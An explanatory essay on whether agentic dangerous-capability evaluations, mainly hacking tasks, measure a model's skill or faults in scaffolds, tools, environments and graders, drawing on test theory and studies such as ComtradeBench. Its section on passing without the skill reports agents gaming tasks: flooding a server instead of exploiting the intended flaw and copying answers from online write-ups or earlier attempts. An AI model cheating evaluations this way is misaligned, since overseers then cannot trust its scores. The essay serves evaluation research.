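# Do agentic capability evaluations measure the target skill or tooling friction?

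## What an agentic capability evaluation measures, and where tooling friction enters

An agentic capability evaluation gives an AI model tools and a multi-step task, and the evaluator uses the success rate as evidence of a skill. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists debugging software and finding security vulnerabilities as typical tasks. The model acts, observes the result, and acts again. *Methodological Challenges in Agentic Evaluations of AI Systems* treats this interaction with an environment as the main difference from older benchmarks, which mostly asked questions and graded the answers.

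That interaction brings a measurement problem. A model can only write text, so other software has to turn the text into actions and return the results. A fault anywhere in this process can make a competent attempt fail, and the final score then looks the same as if the model had been incompetent. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excluded agentic evaluations from its best practices for testing models because the reliability of the agent, the design of the software around it and the configuration of the test environment raise extra questions of method.

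### One task from prompt to grade

In an invented example, an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a web application. The evaluator sets up two virtual computers on a closed network, a workstation for the agent and a server running a small invoicing website. The evaluator has planted a flaw in the website's invoice export page, which returns any file on the server if the request names the file in the right way. One file on the server contains a secret string. In the prompt, the evaluator gives the agent the website's address and asks for the secret.

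A program called the scaffold (many sources say "harness") sends this prompt to the model, along with descriptions of a command line, a file editor and a command for submitting an answer. The model replies with text. If the text contains a well-formed request to run something, the scaffold runs it on the workstation, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. In a good attempt, the model looks for open services on the server, browses the site, notices that the export page takes a file name, and tries a few names, which the server refuses. The model then writes a short script to try variants, obtains a configuration file containing an administrator's password, logs in, finds the secret and submits it. That might take twenty steps. The scaffold also counts tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and ends the attempt if the count reaches two million. When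 the attempt ends, a grading program compares the submitted string with the planted one and records a pass or a fail. The evaluator runs ten attempts, six of which pass, and reports 60%.

That 60% depended on six things: the model, the scaffold, the tools, the environment (the two computers, their files and the network between them), the token budget and the grader. The model picked the actions, but only based on what the scaffold showed it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that when a conversation outgrows what a model can read at once, the scaffold determines what gets dropped. A crude scaffold drops the oldest material first, which in the invoicing task might be the page that revealed the flaw. Establishing what the model saw can also take some work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log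 analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the model receives instructions from the benchmark, the scaffold and the company that serves it, and that these sometimes conflict.

### What the score is for

Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to make decisions about a model, not only to rank it against others. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the aim as determining whether a model has abilities that could raise the risk of severe harm, such as by automating sophisticated cyberattacks. A low result can support the claim that the model's risk is acceptable even without added safeguards. A high result is a warning, and the developer responds with safeguards or more demanding tests.

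Companies usually write down the dividing line in advance and call it a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches the "High" threshold cannot be deployed until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, so somebody has to show that the model is below that tier. Not every company has a cyber threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists one company, Anthropic, as having none, because version 3.0 of its policy dropped the category.

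One genuine success is enough to show that a model can break into the invoicing site, but ten failures leave open whether the model lacked the ability or something got in its way. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent* that current practice readily produces evidence that a capability is present but rarely produces rigorous evidence that it is absent. Tooling friction is therefore most damaging when a developer wants to use a low score as reassurance.

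Tooling friction can also distort comparisons between models. The Frontier Model Forum describes an approach in which a developer argues that a new model is safe because it scores consistently below an older one that the developer already considered safe enough to release. If the new model scores lower only because it is worse at using the tools in that test, the argument fails, and nobody could tell from the scores alone.

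### Skill, friction and elicitation

The target skill is the ability the evaluator set out to measure, here finding and exploiting a software flaw. Tooling friction is difficulty that comes from the scaffold, tools, environment, budget or grader and is not part of that skill. Test designers use the term construct validity for how well a score reflects the target skill. Elicitation is the evaluator's work to bring out the model's best performance, through better prompts and tools, a larger budget or further training.

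METR (2024) gives several reasons to elicit a model's capabilities instead of testing the model as it comes. People who steal a model, or download one that its developer has published, can retrain it. If many people use a model, some will find prompts and tools that the evaluator never tried. A developer might have adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. The EU code also requires elicitation, and the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the standard as state-of-the-art methods that minimise underestimation and match what potential misusers could manage. The elicitation gap is the capability that the evaluator still fails to bring out.

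Friction can enter through any part of the setup other than the model, including the scaffold. Some models have no built-in format for calling tools, so they write each call as JSON, a common notation for structured data, which the scaffold has to interpret. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the model adds a stray comma at the end of a list. A strict scaffold records a failed call, while a forgiving one repairs the text and continues. The same output can therefore lead to failure or success, with no difference in the model's hacking ability.

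An unfamiliar tool can cause trouble even for a strong model. In *Better Models*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) investigated why a coding scaffold called Pi kept rejecting file edits from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Pi's edit tool expects a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. The model supplied both but added fields that do not exist, such as "requireUnique". In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the replacement text was byte-for-byte correct. About 20% of calls failed this way when Ronacher continued one user's session, but a fresh one-line request never triggered the fault. Older Anthropic models did not make this error. These are one developer's tests on selected transcripts, so the 20% is not a general rate, but they show that a call can be rejected even when the model knew what to change.

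Missing software in the test environment can lower an agent's score. Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at Transluce, which builds tools for inspecting AI systems, raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing Python packages that the default setup lacked. Scoring errors can also distort the result after the agent has finished its work. A bug in the scoring of HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance.

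Some friction is deliberate. In one of its test suites, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) caps agents at 2.5 million tokens and runs them in a simple scaffold. The institute says both choices artificially lower success rates. It keeps them because scores remain comparable across models, and because without the cap the newest models succeed too often for the suite to be used to estimate how long a task they can handle. This seems reasonable for tracking progress, but the scores are not an upper limit on what the models can do.

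It is harder to say how much tooling friction occurs in practice. Kirgis and colleagues report that tool-use errors account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. That figure is at best an upper limit on one sort of friction, because some tool errors reflect a lack of skill. For example, a model that cannot work out how to use an ordinary network scanner from its manual is arguably worse at hacking.

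### Passing without the skill

Evaluations can also overstate an agent's skill. CAISI searched its old transcripts, the full records of what agents wrote and did, for tasks that agents had passed in unintended ways. In CVE-Bench, an agent must exploit a known vulnerability to produce a visible effect on a server, which an automatic grader checks for. One task required GPT-4o to use a particular flaw to send the server into an infinite loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with endless random data until it stopped responding, and the grader marked the task as passed. On Cybench, which uses tasks from past hacking competitions, GPT-5 took answers from online write-ups three times and OpenAI's o3 did so once. CAISI also found that agents had come across a Cybench answer that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

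In the invoicing task, the equivalent would be a copy of the secret string on the agent's own workstation. An agent that searched the disk would score 100% without showing whether it could break into websites. CAISI found successful cheating relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. Friction and cheating can affect the same test, and there is no reason to expect their effects to cancel out.

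### Why long tasks magnify friction

Suppose an agent has all the skill a 20-step task requires and never makes a mistake of its own. Suppose also that each step carries an independent 3% chance of a tool fault from which the agent cannot recover. The attempt succeeds only if all 20 steps escape the fault. The chance of that is 0.97 to the power 20, or 54%. With a 1% chance per step it is 0.99 to the power 20, or 82%. For tasks of other lengths, the perfectly skilled agent would score as follows:

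| Steps in the task | 1% fatal faults per step | 3% fatal faults per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 86% |
| 20 | 82% | 54% |
| 32 | 72% | 38% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |

A fault rate that an evaluator might ignore on five-step tasks dominates the result at a hundred steps, and evaluators need longer tasks to challenge better models. UK AISI built a simulated attack on a corporate network, "The Last Ones", with 32 steps that would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, averaged 22 steps but finished only 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos did better, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. These figures do not show how many attempts ended because the model lacked skill and how many ended for other reasons. They do show that the two ways of scoring can give very different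 results. An agent that stops at step 25 gets credit for most of the work if evaluators count steps, but none if they count only finished attacks.

Most faults are not fatal, so this calculation deliberately overstates their effect. Pi returns an error message when it rejects an edit, and the model usually tries again. If an agent recovers from a share *r* of its faults, a fault rate of *f* becomes a fatal fault rate of *f*(1 − *r*). An agent with a 3% fault rate that recovers from two thirds of its faults has a fatal fault rate of 1% per step and succeeds on 82% of 20-step tasks. If it recovers from nine in ten, it succeeds on 94%. Recovery also helps when faults are much more common. If the fault rate were 20% and every fault were fatal, a 20-step task would succeed about 1% of the time. With up to three independent tries at each step, it would succeed 85% of the time.

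But retries use tokens. With a 20% fault rate and unlimited retries, 20 steps need 25 calls on average, and an agent close to its budget may run out before it finishes. A fault that the agent could have recovered from early in the attempt then becomes fatal late in it. Tries also aren't always independent. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions available in a simulated online shop and changed nothing else. The score of one small model, which earlier researchers had trained on recordings of tool use, fell from 61 to below 5. Agents trained this way may keep calling the old names, in which case extra tries help very little.

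Skill and friction are also harder to separate because an agent can sometimes recover from friction. METR designs its tasks to isolate the abilities to reason, explore and recover from errors, so recovery is part of what it wants to measure. If the invoicing workstation lacks a Python package, a resourceful agent might write the missing function itself, and an evaluator learns something about the agent if it fails to do so. The evaluator learns very little from a failure when the scaffold has cut the website's address out of the prompt.

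A score of 54% on a 20-step task could come from a flawless agent whose tools break fatally at 3% of steps, or from an agent that makes a fatal mistake at 3% of steps with tools that never break. Zhu and colleagues call the corresponding difficulty in comparisons between models an identification problem. Repeating the same test will not solve it, because more attempts only make the 54% estimate more precise. Showing that a low score reflects a missing skill requires other evidence.

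## Stating the claim and deciding what counts as friction

When a scaffold rejects a badly formatted command, the failure counts as tooling friction only if formatting commands correctly is not part of the skill being tested. An evaluator therefore has to state what the score is meant to measure before discounting any failures. Exam designers have argued about this for decades, and much of the vocabulary of AI evaluation comes from them.

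The psychologist Samuel Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score and not to the test itself. The same test can be valid for one conclusion but not another.

### Irrelevant difficulty, irrelevant easiness and missing content

Messick described two broad threats to validity: construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out important parts of the skill, and construct-irrelevant variance, where something outside the skill affects the scores. If a test of subject knowledge uses difficult prose, poor readers get scores that are too low for what they know, which Messick called construct-irrelevant difficulty. If a sight-reading exam happens to use a piece that a musician has already practised, the score is too high, which is construct-irrelevant easiness.

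Most tooling friction is construct-irrelevant difficulty, meaning that it makes a task harder for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. The Cybench answers that agents found online had the opposite effect, making those tasks easier for reasons unrelated to hacking skill. A hacking evaluation that uses only flawed websites would underrepresent network attacks, because a real attacker also steals passwords and moves between machines. A model could fail every website task and still be dangerous on a network with weak passwords.

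Messick thought that both threats were present in every assessment, so an evaluator cannot expect to remove them completely. He gave no general list of what counts as irrelevant, and called the question "a tricky and contentious issue", to be settled by evidence and argument about the particular skill. Difficult prose is a legitimate part of a test if an employer wants the test to predict performance in a job that requires both subject knowledge and reading. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but the US council of mathematics teachers included it in a broader ability that it called mathematical power.

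### From a score to a decision

Messick's categories describe how a score can be misleading, but not which problem an evaluator should look for first. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the professional standards of the time explained how to collect each kind of evidence but gave little help in choosing between them, so testers could collect whatever was convenient. He proposed writing out the reasoning that leads from a score to a conclusion or decision, which he called the interpretive argument, and then testing its most doubtful assumptions.

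Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to place students in calculus or a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra without much systematic error, and that the pass mark is set correctly. It also assumes, usually without mentioning it, that the remedial course works. If that course teaches nothing, the college should not use even an accurate algebra test to send students there. He thought that hidden assumptions like this were more likely to cause trouble than errors of logic.

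Such an argument can involve several kinds of inference. The college generalises from one sitting of the test to other days and other examiners. It extrapolates from short multiple-choice questions to the use of algebra in a calculus class. It relies on a theory of why students fail calculus, and its final decision depends on how much it minds students failing. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on assessment by simulation, adds an earlier step, from the performance to the score, and the score has to capture the important aspects of the performance. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Kane held that an interpretation is not valid if it is poorly defined or depends on doubtful assumptions, so a vague claim fails before anyone collects data.

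### A safety claim written out

Suppose an evaluator tests the claim "this model cannot carry out a network attack unaided" by building five closed networks and giving the model ten attempts at each, and all fifty attempts fail. Deciding to release the model based on those failures requires at least five inferences.

| Inference | What the evaluator assumes | How the assumption could be false |
|---|---|---|
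| From the attempt to the score | The grader recorded a fail only when the attack failed | The agent found the secret but submitted it with an extra space |
| From these attempts to further attempts | Later attempts on similar networks would also fail | The model succeeds about once in fifty tries |
| From failure to a missing skill | The model failed because it could not attack networks | The scaffold cut off a long output that contained a password |
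| From test networks to real ones | Real networks are no easier to attack | Many real networks run old software with well-known flaws |
| From a missing skill to a release | Nobody will supply what the model lacks | An attacker retrains the model or builds better tools |

More attempts help with only one of these inferences. If each attempt independently had a 5.8% chance of success, fifty failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, so fifty failures cannot rule out a success rate that high. After five hundred straight failures, the highest success rate not ruled out by the same standard would be about 0.6%. But if the scaffold cuts off the same password every time, five hundred failures are no better evidence of a missing skill than fifty.

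The claim also needs more precise wording. "Network attack" could mean breaking into an undefended office network or into a bank with a security team. "Cannot" could mean never, or too rarely to matter. "Unaided" is the hardest word to define, because every model needs software to run its commands. A sensible reading is that no person helps after the attack begins, though someone may have prepared the scaffold and tools beforehand. On that reading, a failure with one poor scaffold is weak evidence for the claim, since the person preparing the attack could have chosen a better one.

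An evaluator following Kane's advice would begin with the most doubtful assumption. When the claim is that an agent lacks a capability, this will often be the assumption that the agent failed because it lacked the skill, since a flawless agent with unreliable tools can get the same score as an unskilled one.

### The boundary moves with the claim

A debugger is a program that pauses another program and displays its memory. To exploit a memory flaw, a hacker has to work out what the program was doing when it crashed, which usually requires a debugger or a similar tool. A model that cannot interpret the debugger's output therefore lacks part of the target skill. Following a particular scaffold's output format is not part of that skill, because the format is only a choice made by whoever wrote the scaffold, and an attacker using another scaffold would never encounter it.

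One way to sort difficulties is to ask whether they would remain if a competent attacker rebuilt the setup. The agent would still have to understand a crashed program, but it would no longer have to write a particular kind of JSON. Some difficulties fall in between, such as keeping track of earlier work during a long attack. A better scaffold could list the passwords the agent has already tried, but it could not as easily identify which of a thousand earlier observations had become important.

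The answer also depends on whether the claim is about the model, about the model with a particular scaffold, or about what a capable attacker could do with the model:

| Cause of failure | Claim about the model | Claim about the model in this scaffold | Claim about the model in a capable attacker's hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the debugger's output | Missing skill | Missing skill | Missing skill, unless the attacker steps in |
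| Gets the scaffold's command format wrong | Friction | Part of the result | Friction |
| Runs out of tokens | Friction | Part of the result | Friction, up to what the attacker can afford |
| Refuses to attack | Friction | Part of the result | Friction, if the attacker can get around the refusal |

An evaluation with a single scaffold directly measures only the model in that scaffold. A company needs this result if it plans to sell exactly that combination. A claim about the model alone requires evidence that the result doesn't depend much on the scaffold, and a claim about a capable attacker also requires thorough elicitation. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar point about token limits. A token limit can invalidate a claim about general hacking ability, but it is one of the conditions in a claim about a specific model, scaffold and budget.

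Safety decisions usually concern what an attacker could do, so this is the claim evaluators should normally try to support. It is also the hardest of the three claims to support with a low score.

### Why averaging does not remove friction

Test theory has a simple equation for the relationship between a score and an ability. The observed score *φ* is the true score *θ* plus an error *ε*:

*φ* = *θ* + *ε*

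The theory assumes that the error averages to zero and is unrelated to the true score. A student has a bad day, then a good one, and over many equivalent tests the average approaches the student's true score. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argue that nearly all AI evaluations adopt this theory without stating it whenever they report an average success rate. They also argue that it is wrong for current AI systems, whose performance shifts systematically with phrasing, settings and context. Their more realistic version adds terms for these shifts:

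*φ* = *θ* + *s*(phrasing) + *r*(settings) + *g*(context) + … + *ε*

Tooling friction can be treated as one of the extra terms. Suppose a model would succeed on 80% of tasks with good tools, but a scaffold lowers this by 20 percentage points. Ten attempts might give 50% or 70% by luck. A thousand attempts would give close to 60%, with a narrow margin of error that excludes 80%. If a second model has the same ability but loses only 5 points to the scaffold, it will appear 15 points better.

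Jo and Wilson define ability as average performance over the natural ways of phrasing a question. Averaging over scaffolds in the same way would be a poor choice for a dangerous-capability evaluation. If a model succeeds 10%, 20% and 60% of the time in three scaffolds, its average is 30%, but an attacker who knows these rates will use the third scaffold.

Another theory that Jo and Wilson discuss, the cognitive diagnostic model, helps show how skill and friction can be confused. It treats each question as requiring a set of skills. In one common version, a person who has every required skill answers correctly except for an occasional slip, and a person who lacks even one succeeds only by a lucky guess. Suppose a hacking task requires both hacking skill and the ability to write the scaffold's command format. A model that can hack but can't write the format will fail about as often as a model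 that can't hack at all, and adding more such tasks won't distinguish the two. A task that requires only the format would help. If a model passes that task but fails the hacking tasks, its failures are evidence about its hacking skill. If it fails both, trouble with the format may explain the hacking failures.

Jo and Wilson tested how much the choice of theory matters by giving eight language tasks to seven small open models. One theory assumed that some questions, such as those about movie recommendations, depended on social reasoning, so poor answers lowered the estimate of that skill. A second theory, which also included world knowledge, gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning from the same answers, because a lack of world knowledge could explain many of the errors. These were short questions and not agentic tasks, but an evaluator of agentic tasks whose theory includes only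 hacking skill will likewise count every failure against that skill.

They propose that evaluators publish an "Evaluation Card" stating what a higher score means, what skills the tasks require, which sources of variation the evaluator held fixed or averaged over, and whether the conclusions survive under other plausible theories. They also consider the objection that benchmarks are engineering tools, useful for quick comparisons even if nobody knows precisely what they measure. This seems a fair defence when a developer compares this week's training run with last week's, but it is much less convincing when the developer cites the same score as evidence that a model is safe to release.

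### What benchmark designers do at present

Many benchmark designers say little about what they are measuring. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 61% treated the ability as a combination of several abilities, and only 53% presented any evidence of construct validity. The papers date from 2018 to 2024 and cover language models in general, so the figures may differ for recent agentic evaluations.

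In 21% of the benchmarks, at least some answers had to be in a structured format such as JSON, which can itself be hard for a model. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries, so that evaluators can tell poor formatting from poor performance on the task. If a task requires background knowledge that the evaluator doesn't want to measure, they recommend first checking whether the model has it and adjusting the scores accordingly. They also recommend measuring each part of a composite ability individually. For network attacks, this might mean separate tasks for finding machines, exploiting a flaw and moving through the network, plus a harmless control task that uses the same tools.

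This advice mostly concerns difficulties that the test adds, but a scaffold can also do part of the work the test is supposed to measure.

### The ownership test

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) propose a check for that problem. It compares the decisions that the benchmark's designers claim to measure with the decisions that the scaffold leaves to the model. Every decision in the first set must also be in the second, or in their notation, *D*claimed ⊆ *D*model. If the benchmark fails, its designers can either return the missing decisions to the model or describe the score as the performance of the model and scaffold together.

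Passing the check is necessary but not sufficient. The model's choices must also vary and affect the result. In one experiment, the model could respond to a fault by retrying or skipping the page. The three models tested never skipped in 120 attempts. The decision was formally theirs, but the scores contained no information about how well they made it.

They developed the test on ComtradeBench, a benchmark that some of them had built earlier. In its tasks, a simulated data service supplies trade records one page at a time. The service is designed to return temporary errors, repeat some rows, and mix in summary rows that look like ordinary records. The agent has to fetch every page, retry after errors, remove the duplicates and summaries, and submit the clean records with a log of its work. The benchmark is meant to measure how reliably a model can do this when things go wrong.

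The original scaffold automatically retried failed requests, moved through the pages, cleaned the data and submitted the result, while the model did little more than choose the query and when to stop. On the published leaderboard, two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5 out of 100. A script with no language model scored 96.8. Two open models of very different sizes, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, got identical scores on every repetition of one task.

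The grader had a separate fault. It awarded points in six categories but never compared the submitted records with the correct ones. For example, it checked the number of rows against the number the agent reported. Zhang and colleagues gave it 2,345 invented records with a tidy log, and it awarded 0.987 out of 1. The correct records received the same score, and an empty submission with a good log received 0.648. Correct records with a contradictory report lost about 0.4. In Messick's terms, this grader made the task irrelevantly easy for an agent that fabricated data and irrelevantly difficult for an honest agent that documented its work poorly.

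### The two-by-two repair

Zhang and colleagues changed the scaffold and the grader separately and then together. Their new scaffold left every decision to the model. Their new grader compared the submission with the correct records and calculated F1, a standard measure that combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of correct records that the agent submitted. An F1 of 1 means a perfect submission, and 0 means that it contains no correct records. They ran seven models five times each on a task with duplicated rows:

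| Scaffold | Model | F1 | Original grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Each of the seven models | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Model decides | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| Model decides | Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| Model decides | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| Model decides | GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| Model decides | GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| Model decides | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |
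| Model decides | GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With the original scaffold, all seven models submitted byte-identical data. The data was correct, so a better grader gave every model full marks. Those marks accurately describe the model and scaffold together, but they don't distinguish one model from another.

Changing only the scaffold separated the models' scores, but the scores did not match the quality of the submitted data. The original grader scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 well above GPT-5 although both had submitted perfect data, and it gave Llama more than half marks for submissions with no correct records. Repairing the grader as well made the scores match the quality of the data. Four models still tied at 1.000, so this task is too easy to rank the best ones.

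The wider spread comes from a separate run of eight models on five tasks, with ten repetitions of each task and both repairs in place. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average F1, at 0.974. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.92 and 0.94, and GPT-4o scored 0.805. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored 0.000.

Of the nine benchmarks whose graders Zhang and colleagues examined, only ComtradeBench graded purely on form and self-reporting. The grader of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, correctly rejected corrupted results. But switching between τ-bench's four scaffolds changed one model's score by as much as 0.267. That figure is rough, since each combination of model and scaffold had only 15 tasks and one attempt per task, and repeating one combination changed its score by 0.133. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that a τ-bench score supports a claim about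 a model with its scaffold, not about the model alone.

### Giving the model every step adds new friction

The zeros at the bottom of the new ranking are hard to interpret because the repaired version requires the model to write out every cleaned record again in a single submission command. Llama submitted an empty set of records, and Qwen never produced a valid submission. Zhang and colleagues concede that these zeros come from a failure to assemble the submission and do not show that the models made bad decisions about faulty data. The spread from 0.974 to 0.000 therefore reflects both the skill ComtradeBench is meant to measure and the ability to copy out records.

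This chore is more severe in a larger task with 750 records. Each record takes about 54 tokens to write, so a complete submission needs roughly 40,000 tokens. Most models had an output limit of 6,000 tokens, enough for about 111 records. Even if all of those were correct, the agent would have submitted only 15% of the data, so its F1 could not exceed 0.26. Models with a 12,000-token limit could reach at most 0.46. The best average was 0.127, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.043. Zhang and colleagues excluded this task from the ranking because it measured output limits.

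The tasks in the ranking have between 25 and 60 records, which would take at most about 3,200 tokens to copy, so the output limit doesn't explain Llama's zeros there. Llama may instead be bad at writing long structured commands. Whether that counts as friction again depends on the claim. A programmer who wanted this data would have a script save it to a file instead of retyping it, so retyping is friction if the claim is about handling unreliable data services, but it is the target skill if the claim is about copying structured text accurately.

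Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two problems with an intermediate scaffold, which handled the paging and the final file but let the model decide whether to retry or skip after a fault. Llama obtained about 83% of the records in this version. But no model ever skipped in this experiment, and a script that always retried would have done equally well. So neither Llama's 83% nor its later 0% shows whether its judgement is good or bad, and the experiments don't establish how well it can handle the faults.

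GPT-4o's result on the duplicates task is also misleading. In a follow-up with 30 attempts, it always began by requesting page 0, although the service numbers its pages from 1. The service rejected the request with a message that marked the error as worth retrying, as it did for temporary faults. GPT-4o eventually tried page 1 in 14 attempts and removed the duplicates perfectly in all of them. In the other 16, it repeated the same request until it gave up, and submitted nothing. Its low score therefore came entirely from failing to fetch the data. These failures are friction if the claim is about cleaning data. They are relevant to a claim about recovering from errors, though the misleading error message made the test harsher than it first appears.

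A control task of the kind Bean and colleagues recommend would help interpret Llama's results. The evaluator could give Llama 25 clean records, with no faults to handle, and ask it to submit them in the same way. If it failed, its zeros on the main tasks would not be evidence of how well it handles faults. Zhang and colleagues also suggest letting models submit records in several batches or submit only the records' ID numbers. Either change would reduce the copying but still leave the model to decide what to fetch and what to discard.

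The same approach would work for a hacking evaluation. The scaffold could accept commands in several formats and remove stray commas, because neither requires any judgement about the attack. If it also scanned the network and flagged the machine that looked vulnerable, it would be doing part of the attack, and a success would no longer show that the model could carry out the attack alone.

For a claim about a capable attacker, though, it matters less whether the model or the scaffold did the scanning, since the attacker can use the same scanner. It is then useful to compare the agent with the scaffold running without a model, like the script that scored 96.8 on ComtradeBench. If an automatic scanner and a simple script break into the test network almost as often as the full agent, the agent's success rate shows that the network is vulnerable but is poor evidence that the model has made attackers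 more dangerous.

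## Finding failures caused by the task, the environment or the grader

An evaluator can find some tooling friction by trying the task by hand before any model runs. If the export page of the invoicing website crashes whenever someone opens it, every agent will score 0%, but a person who tries the attack will notice within minutes. Other faults appear only when agents do something the evaluator did not expect, so the evaluator has to read transcripts to find them.

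### Checks before the run

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, compiled an Agentic Benchmark Checklist from 17 widely used benchmarks, from published reports of faults, and from their own experience of building tests. Most of the items cover one of two conditions, which they call task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the target skill. Outcome validity means that the grader records a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. The crashing export page violates task validity, and a grader that rejects the right secret because of an extra space violates outcome validity.

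One check is to run a reference solution, a script that completes the task by a route the evaluator understands. For the invoicing website, the script would fetch the configuration file, log in with the administrator's password and submit the secret. If it passes, the task is possible and the grader accepts at least one correct answer. The script should run on the agent's workstation with the agent's limits, because running it on the evaluator's laptop would not reveal a missing package or a blocked connection.

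Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) also recommends reference solutions, and says that when a leading model scores 0% over many attempts, the task is usually broken. That rule of thumb suits a company testing its own product, because the model should be able to do most of the tasks. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, 0% may well be the model's true score. The developer would also like to report 0%, so a passing reference solution is more important.

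An agent that does nothing should fail, but one tested by Zhu, Jin and colleagues scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, above the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. In these tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and follows the airline's written policy. In 38% of them, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an unchanged database. The do-nothing agent returned only empty responses and passed all of these. Including the entire database in the reply would have raised its score to 40%, because a few other tasks only required certain text to appear somewhere in the answer.

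The evaluator should also log in to the workstation and check that the files named in the prompt exist, that the tools start, and that the network gives access to the target but not to the answers. Every attempt needs a fresh copy of this environment. Anthropic's engineers saw Claude gain an advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Shared resources can also cause failures. If ten attempts fail because the same server ran out of memory, the evaluator has one observation about the server and learns very little about the model.

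Graders need to be tested on correct answers in several forms, near misses and nonsense. Some faults are simple, such as a CORE-Bench grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. In several of METR's tasks, the instructions told the agent to reach a stated score but the grader required it to exceed that score, so models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

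Wrong answers are at least as useful for this test as right ones. CVE-Bench, the benchmark of known web vulnerabilities, includes an attack in which the hacker makes a database pause whenever a guess is right and reads the answer from the delays. Its grader searched the database log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that this inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Testing the grader on a query with an unexecuted pause command would have exposed the fault before any model ran.

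Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the full checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how their designers reported results. These counts don't show how much each flaw mattered, but the researchers measured the effect for some benchmarks. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points because its random tests changed the numbers in the input but never its shape or memory layout. OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, understated one leading agent's score on its Chrome browser tasks by 28 points because websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks.

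### Memory limits and infrastructure errors

A task can pass all of these checks and still fail at random when hundreds of attempts run on rented servers. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026), by Gian Segato, examines this problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling software and training small models. Each task comes with a recommended amount of processing power and memory. Anthropic's scores differed from those on the official leaderboard because of how strictly the servers enforced these amounts.

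A server can guarantee a task some memory and, separately, set a limit above which it kills the task. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so even a brief spike above it ended the attempt. The official leaderboard's servers tolerated short spikes. Segato then kept the model, the scaffold and the tasks fixed and tried six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

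Preventing crashes accounted for less than half of that rise. Between the strict setting and the threefold one, errors dropped by nearly two thirds, but the success rate did not change detectably, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between the threefold setting and no limit, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so preventing crashes could explain at most 1.6 points of the gain, even if every attempt saved from a crash had passed. Segato attributes the improvement to approaches that need a lot of memory. In a task on fitting a statistical network, some models first install a large set of data-science packages. This works with generous memory, but when memory is tight the attempt crashes during installation, although a model that wrote the mathematics from scratch could have succeeded.

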